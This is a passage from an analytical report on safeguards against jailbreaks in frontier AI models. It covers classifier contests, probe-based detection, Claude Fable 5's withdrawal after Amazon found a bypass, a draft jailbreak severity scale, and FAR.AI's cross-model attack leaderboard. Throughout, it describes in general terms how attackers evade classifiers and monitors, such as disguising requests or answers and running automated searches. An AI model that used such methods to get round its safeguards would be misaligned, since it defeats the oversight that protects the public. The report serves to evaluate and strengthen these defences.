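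On the sixth and seventh days of the contest, four participants got past the classifiers on all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. A second participant's method was borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and rework the approach for several questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but neither had one method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

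The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain the classifiers after someone got past them, as CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports it did before bringing back Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

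The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic was looking only for universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues had a partial answer to this objection, based on a simple model of a process with many steps. They assumed that the attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant, and that the steps were independent. The attacker would then have only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step process.

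The calculation is reasonable for a novice who needs help with everything. It applies much less to someone with laboratory training who is stuck on two steps, for whom Willison's partial jailbreak may be enough. The two participants who cleared all eight levels without a universal method also show that an attacker can get everything by switching between methods, though this takes more work.

### What the successor changed

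*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the first design further and found that attackers could hide a request among harmless text or disguise an answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get worse advice. But because the two attacks differed in how much they lowered the score, the researchers worried that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

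Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the first design. To save money, they then had a small classifier check everything and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, which made the decision. A false alarm at the first stage adds only a little computation, so the developer can set a low threshold for passing things on. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier.

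In the final production system, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's score.

Red-teamers tried to get all four systems to answer eight target questions. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", which Cunningham and colleagues define as attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

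| System | Computation, relative to first design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reported saving in computation is large and credible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the new system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4. The same post claims an 87% fall in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of that fall must have come from something other than the new architecture.

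The gain in robustness is uncertain. Testers sent the production system 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that answered all eight questions at the half-detail standard. At the cascade's rate of failure, however, that many queries would turn up 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no evidence that the production system is stronger than the cascade. At the first design's rate, the average would be 3.7, but testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time if discoveries were independent. The bounties, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between tests.

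Hours of human red-teaming are a weak guide to how long a classifier would last against an automated attack. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced what it believed was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack relied only on information about whether the system blocked each input.

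### Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations, the numbers it computes for every token, by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ holds the activations, $w$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

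Training a probe to work mid-answer is awkward because the training labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may open with the same innocent words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and weight each position $t$ in proportion to $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ here controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. This gives almost no weight to an innocent opening and a great deal to a confident false alarm.

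They also found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely about attacks than two separate classifiers did. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe combined with one classifier stopped more of them than two classifiers combined. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of layers add more protection than copies of one kind.

Anthropic adds that probes are harder to evade, because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activity. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe, on a much weaker model, blocked none of the prompts they had optimised against it. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes could fail even when nobody had targeted them.

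Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with short prompts and some multi-turn conversations. They tested the probes on other kinds of input, including prompts of mostly code that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Short attacks | Very long prompts | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten by an AI |
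|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Selected probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The simple linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but the harmless tokens still outweigh the request. The selected probe instead uses the score of the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens, which solved most of the problem without training on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

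Looking for the worst stretch also makes false alarms more likely, because a detector has a million chances to raise one in a prompt of a million tokens. One variant caught every attack in long prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe wrongly flagged 1.2%.

Multi-turn conversations and attacks rewritten by an AI model remained difficult. Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten set adaptive, but in its final form the attacking model rewrote each request only once, without learning from the probe's output. A 42% miss rate is poor against such a weak attacker. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and warn that many of their comparisons have wide margins of error.

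Probes are still useful as a cheap first stage. Kramár and colleagues used a probe alone for the clear cases and sent the other prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini to detect misuse for computer attacks. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has similar classifiers, which pause an answer until a second check determines whether it should continue.

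### How long experts need to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also includes Davies's record of breaking every model. Under the universal jailbreaks the report counts, a model gives forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

The same publication describes the two tests behind the rise Davies reported, from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Both concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the second required the experts to develop a new attack. A novice is expected to need far longer. The times measure how long it took to make the model comply, not whether its answers were correct or a novice could use them.

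The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests in the test, which concerned computer attacks, including requests in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the final version.

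The six-hour figure is for a different subject from the seven-hour one, so it is not a step back. It may even be progress, since Davies's team needed only around ten minutes for requests outside biology on an earlier model. But the model, the subject and probably the attackers were different, so one new figure cannot extend the trend.

OpenAI responded with far more testing of its own. *GPT-5.6*, the safety document for the next model, reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of high-end graphics processor time. The company also says it reproduces, fixes and retests the jailbreaks that people report. The computing time shows how hard OpenAI searched, but it can't be converted into the hours an outside expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

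### Does effort matter more than the model's ability?

The UK AI Security Institute shares Davies's view that a company's investment matters more to a model's robustness than the model's ability does. To check this, it compared models' scores on a science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

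That is good evidence that ability alone does not protect a model, but the comparison did not measure effort. The wide differences between companies fit the Institute's explanation, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Still, companies differ in many ways besides the effort they put into safeguards.

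Experiments that keep the model's ability fixed are more persuasive. In one such experiment, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts against Claude with different safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time with no refusal training and 14% with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rates are low, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filters. Even so, nearly all the improvement came from the classifiers.

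More capable models do make better classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. A company with strong models can therefore get more protection from the same amount of work, if it is willing to pay to run a large classifier.

The Institute also points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that its filter does not. Wei and colleagues warned about this gap when they argued that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old classifier may weaken its protection even if no one invents a new attack.

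## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic's most powerful public model went offline for almost three weeks after the US government acted on a report that its safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

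In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had still warned at launch that probably no model could be made fully resistant.

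Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers, and that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

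On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can therefore withdraw it within hours. But export controls were a poor response to a jailbreak, because they restrict users by nationality and a jailbreak works just as well for an American. The shutdown also hurt uninvolved businesses. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), companies in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost, without notice, systems they had built into their daily work.

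### How serious was the bypass?

The government treated the bypass as a matter of national security but said little publicly about why. Anthropic says the directive contained no specific details of the concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models down. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says a US official confirmed the directive, which the firm calls the first known use of export controls of this kind.

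When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", without explaining what the danger had been. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Officials had good reason not to publish details of a working bypass, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose.

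Amazon's side is also hard to reconstruct. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, took its findings to the Commerce Department rather than directly to Anthropic. An investor would normally prefer to settle such a problem quietly, so Amazon may have thought the findings were serious. But descriptions of what the researchers achieved come mainly from Anthropic.

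Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it called the flaws minor, relatively simple and already known. By 30 June it had tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, foreigners could get elsewhere anything the directive kept from them.

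These tests are good evidence against the claim that Amazon's particular results were dangerous, but weaker evidence against the claim that the method was. Someone who finds a way past a safeguard may demonstrate it only on easy examples, and a weaker model's success on those can't show what Fable 5 would have done with harder ones. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published the evidence an outsider would need to check this.

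Anthropic's account also changed a little. In its first statement, it mentioned only the finding of flaws, and in the second it added the attack code. Anthropic described everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work, but its later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development as a "high-risk" activity. The description is generous but not false, since defenders do write such code to show that a flaw is real.

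Anthropic is the only source for several other important claims, including that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It is also the only source for the claim that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its opinion is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to ban the model.

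Outside commentators mostly judged the policy rather than reporting tests of their own, so their opinions don't settle what the bypass could do. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the White House had misunderstood which of Fable's behaviours were worrying, and guessed that layered safeguards were holding up for now. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

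Anthropic had a stronger argument against the standard the government seemed to be applying. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. This is hard to dispute, given that Davies's team had broken every model it tried. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

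### What changed before Fable 5 returned

The main repair was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure describes one technique that the developer had already studied. It does not measure how well the classifier would stop a different technique, or a version of the same one that an adaptive attacker had altered. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had similar scores, so the figure is poor evidence of whether the classifier would stop the next attempt to bypass it.

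What counts as a case is also unclear. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 70 attempts. If the classifier instead always missed the same 1% of requests, anyone who found one of them would get through. The percentage also leaves out the chance that Anthropic bans the account before an attempt succeeds.

The figure also leaves out the effect on legitimate users. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give a rate. Anthropic's list of permitted uses includes debugging and secure coding, so some of the flagged requests are for work that the classifiers were never meant to stop.

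#### The safety margin

Fable 5 already blocked a lot of harmless work before the ban because Anthropic had built what it calls a safety margin into the model's classifiers. With this margin, the classifiers block even requests that are probably innocent unless they look clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained.

Besides catching more attacks, the margin limits what an attacker can reach by fooling the classifier. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very dangerous), and the developer is worried only about those above 0.7 but sets the threshold at 0.3. An attacker who can make any request look 0.2 points safer than it is will get through with requests that should have scored up to 0.5, which is still below the level that worries the developer. With the threshold at 0.7, the same trick would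 have worked on requests that should have scored up to 0.9.

Anthropic believes that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a specific harmful behaviour or be universal. The margin does not protect against a trick that makes the most dangerous requests look perfectly safe.

Computer security is a difficult subject in which to draw these lines. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

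- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, give attackers far more than they give defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test it, are part of many security professionals' ordinary work. Fable 5 blocks them for everyone until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but the margin blocks a large share.
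- Benign uses, such as studying logs or installing security updates, should go through.

The boundary between the two middle groups depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, while allowing it to find the rest. But when a user asks Fable 5 to check some code, a classifier may not be able to tell reliably how obscure the code's flaws are. A wide margin is one way to deal with that uncertainty, but it means that more requests from security teams are refused.

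#### Watching for the next bypass

Anthropic also relies on detecting jailbreaks after they happen. From the start, it required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks and repair the safeguards. It acknowledges that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. The records help only if someone examines them before the attacker has finished.

After the ban, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws and often pay for them. It also began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These measures might have changed how the June dispute began, since Anthropic could have fixed a flaw reported to it first without a shutdown, but they would not have required Amazon to report its finding to Anthropic.

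Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Early access would let officials object before hundreds of millions of people had a model, when an objection is much easier to act on.

### A scale for jailbreaks

A wide safety margin guarantees that people will find jailbreaks that unlock nothing dangerous. Companies and governments therefore need a way to tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency, but in June 2026 they had not agreed on one. Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned.

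The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines the level.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Work at expert level, or a large boost to experts, with severe consequences if misused |
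| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a problem in practice. Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic also lowers this score if only an expert could tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, since the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

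Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents a multiplication of the risk, as on a logarithmic scale. It can still produce odd rankings. If the axes carry similar weight, a small gain that is broad, easy to use and public could score as high as a very large gain that is narrow, hard to use and secret.

Anthropic handles such cases by treating the computed level as a minimum. Assessors may not lower it, so a company can't argue down an embarrassing score. Assessors may raise it, for example, if one output is severe enough by itself, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

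The floor protects against only one kind of leniency. A company that assesses its own model also decides the scores that go into the total, and a zero for capability gain stops the process. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, every model it tried could write the same attack code, so the finding would be a CJS-0. An official who thought the method could have unlocked much more would give it a higher score. The scale helps both sides identify what they disagree about, but someone still has to run the tests that would settle it.

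#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic considers a hypothetical case in which a jailbroken model finds it at different dates.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021. On that assumption, the capability gain would have been large, because the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of computers whose owners had no warning. A technique that could find only this flaw would score zero for breadth. But Anthropic specifically mentions a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the final level, so it could have been raised above the floor.

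Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so if the same jailbreak made a current model find it, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be a CJS-0. The score would change even though the model did the same thing in each case.

This is a reasonable way to measure what one jailbreak adds to the danger. It also means that a score can go out of date and usually falls as models improve. But when several companies release models with similar abilities, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little because attackers could use one of the others, even if the models together have made attacks much easier. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June when it pointed to GPT-5.5. A low score therefore indicates that withdrawing this one model would not help much, but the behaviour could still be harmful.

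#### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its own framework in the autumn. According to Kumari's November 2026 newspaper article *Explained*, it also uses four factors: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These are close to Anthropic's axes, with slightly different names. The Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and invited public comments until 21 December.

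Two of Kumari's descriptions differ from Anthropic's in ways that could affect the score. She describes scope as how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is, whereas Anthropic's breadth counts only how many tasks a technique works on. She describes capability gain as the new or restricted capability that the jailbreak unlocks. Taken literally, that would include anything the safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon's finding would then count as a gain even if Haiku 4.5 could do the same, while Anthropic's draft would give it a zero in that case. The companies will need to settle this point before two assessors can expect to reach the same score.

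### GPT-5.6 Sol, and universal jailbreaks without a recall

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute often needed only hours to develop them, and that some worked on long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, including finding flaws and writing code to exploit them.

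OpenAI had hoped that long tasks would offer some protection, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model and an attacker might need a new jailbreak for each one. A universal jailbreak that lasts through the whole task removes that obstacle. The Institute's jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of cyberattack skill.

The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search also barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned off, Sol completed 83.0% of a set of security tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues studied, by contrast, made Claude noticeably worse at science questions. With the safeguards on, Sol at first completed 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and after repairs it completed none. Like Anthropic's 99%, that last result measures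 protection against one attack the developer already knew.

Sol's safeguards were meant to restrict a considerable ability to attack computers. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The Institute cautioned that the network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and judged that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them. OpenAI rated Sol "High" for computer attacks, one level below its top rating, partly because Sol had failed to build complete attacks against well-protected software.

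OpenAI stresses that the Institute had privileged access. Its testers could read the reasoning of the AI system that screens Sol's answers, knew the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers would have none of this, so they would probably need much longer than a few hours, though nobody has measured how much longer.

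It is less reassuring about whether an outsider could succeed at all. The automated attack that the Institute announced in February 2026 beat Anthropic's classifiers using only information about whether each input had been blocked. A policy's wording can also leak, and an attacker can guess much of it from what the model refuses. Privileged access helps testers find weaknesses sooner, but those weaknesses exist whether or not an attacker has found them.

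OpenAI says that before launch it worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, and that the UK AI Security Institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The list of red-teaming posts on the Institute's website, which runs to late November 2026, includes none about Sol's safeguards. The findings are therefore public mainly through OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate them.

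OpenAI's safeguards for Sol, like Anthropic's for Fable 5, inconvenience users by blocking some harmless requests. Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model. Even so, on a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of those about computer attacks and 94.8% of those about biology.

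The US government did intervene, but earlier in the process and more gently. At its request, OpenAI first released a preview to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the public release followed on 9 July. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

Fable 5 was the model that went offline, although on the public evidence the Institute's findings were more serious than Amazon's. Anthropic called Amazon's findings narrow, while the Institute's were universal and covered writing working attacks over long tasks. On Anthropic's draft scale, the Institute's findings would probably score higher for capability gain and breadth, but lower for discoverability while the Institute kept them secret.

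There are reasons to treat the two cases differently. OpenAI could repair Sol's known jailbreaks before its public release, while Fable 5 was already in public use. Mowshowitz also judged Sol less capable than Mythos, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could have released more dangerous abilities. But nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic's problem could also be patched. Anthropic took 18 days to satisfy the government, which is within the one-month deadline that Clymer and colleagues set for their hypothetical developer. That developer would not necessarily have had to take its model offline.

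The comparison does not show which company had the better safeguards. The Institute also helped test Fable 5 before its release, and no one found a universal jailbreak during that testing. But a fair comparison would need testers with the same access, amount of time and definition of success.

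## One test of four competing models, and models anyone can alter

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran such a comparison in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models using the same attacks, access and definition of success: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The testers sent them through the paid interface that any software developer can use.

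The test used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and half were openly malicious. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on over 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and ran the full set only if it had worked on at least half of the requests both times.

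| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

An ordinary refusal test would have shown almost no difference between Gemini and Sol. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Gemini and Sol each answered one request, Grok answered 15 and Fable 5 answered none. All four models refused every openly malicious request. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that stating a malicious purpose made little difference once a jailbreak worked.

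The random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini in biology, although both models did poorly in other domains. SpaceXAI and Google blocked most biology requests, between 81% and 100%, before they reached the model. Outside biology, Google blocked almost nothing at that stage, and the search jailbroke Gemini in all four other domains. Early blocking can't fully explain the results, because SpaceXAI blocked 39% of chemical requests and the search still jailbroke Grok. OpenAI blocked very few chemical requests and the search failed against Sol, so Sol's other safeguards must have stopped it.

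Gleave thinks developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and because dangerous questions are easier to identify in biology than in chemistry. Treaties publicly list chemical weapons, and much of the knowledge needed to make them is also ordinary industrial chemistry.

The biology result is also weaker than it looks, because the automated judge missed many successes. When people labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that the judge had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes, but had missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't be spread quite that evenly, because the same calculation gives 73% for explosives, which is also below the threshold, yet the search found universal jailbreaks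 there. Even so, some of the biology jailbreaks may have worked better than their scores suggest.

Error by the judge is a less likely explanation for the zeros of Fable 5 and Sol. People read 200 responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

### What finding nothing implies about cost

Suppose that a share $p$ of all random combinations would be universal jailbreaks for a model. The chance that 1,000 random picks all miss is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. Anyone who tries 1,000 combinations and finds nothing can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%. For $n$ failures the limit is about

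$$p < \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If the share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would have to work through about 330 combinations on average to find one that worked.

To turn this into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and takes combinations in random order. The attacker screens each one on eight requests and continues with it only if it works on at least half. A combination that survives gets a full test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost of finding the first universal jailbreak is then

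$$\bar c\,\big[\,8 + \bar s\,(103-8)\,\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times r,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of one request, $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the screen, $N$ is the number of combinations tried, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both stages. The last factor, $r$, raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, since ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten different ideas.

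When nothing works, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers replace the zero with 3, the number from the rule of three, and report the result, here $14,200, as a lower bound.

The formula gives higher prices for the two weaker models than the averages in the table, which divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. By the formula, breaking Grok costs between $102 and $206 depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs between $307 and $581. The order of the domains can change too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok for cyberattacks at $24, the lowest of any domain, but by the formula it is the highest of the four domains where Grok broke. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

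The $14,200 figure itself is less reliable. It is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including Grok in biology, even though the companies charge different prices. It also stays the same when the attacker skips the screening and runs the full test on every combination, whereas screening cuts the cost for Gemini in the chemical domain from $3,300 to $307.

The formula gives the same result with and without screening only if nearly every combination passes the screen. On models as hard to break as Fable 5 and Sol, hardly any would probably pass. An attacker would then send about eight requests per combination rather than 103, and the bound would fall to roughly $1,100. Fable 5 and Sol would still be the hardest to break, but the gap between them and Grok would be closer to tenfold than to the hundredfold that FAR.AI advertised.

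A bigger limitation is that the bound applies only to random picks from this set of techniques. The share of combinations that broke Gemini rose from 1.8% to 46% when an experienced person chose them. That person found nothing that worked against Fable 5 or Sol in 500 tries, which is reassuring, but they had to write all 500 in advance.

An adaptive attacker uses each failure to help choose the next attempt instead of drawing from a fixed pool. The chance of success can therefore rise during the attack, and 1,000 failures from unrelated attempts don't set an upper bound on it. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and every request would have cost too much, but a real attacker has to pay for attacks on only one model in one domain.

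This leaves out a lot, since the UK AI Security Institute, using its privileged access, had found universal jailbreaks for Sol in every round of testing. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-protected closed models.

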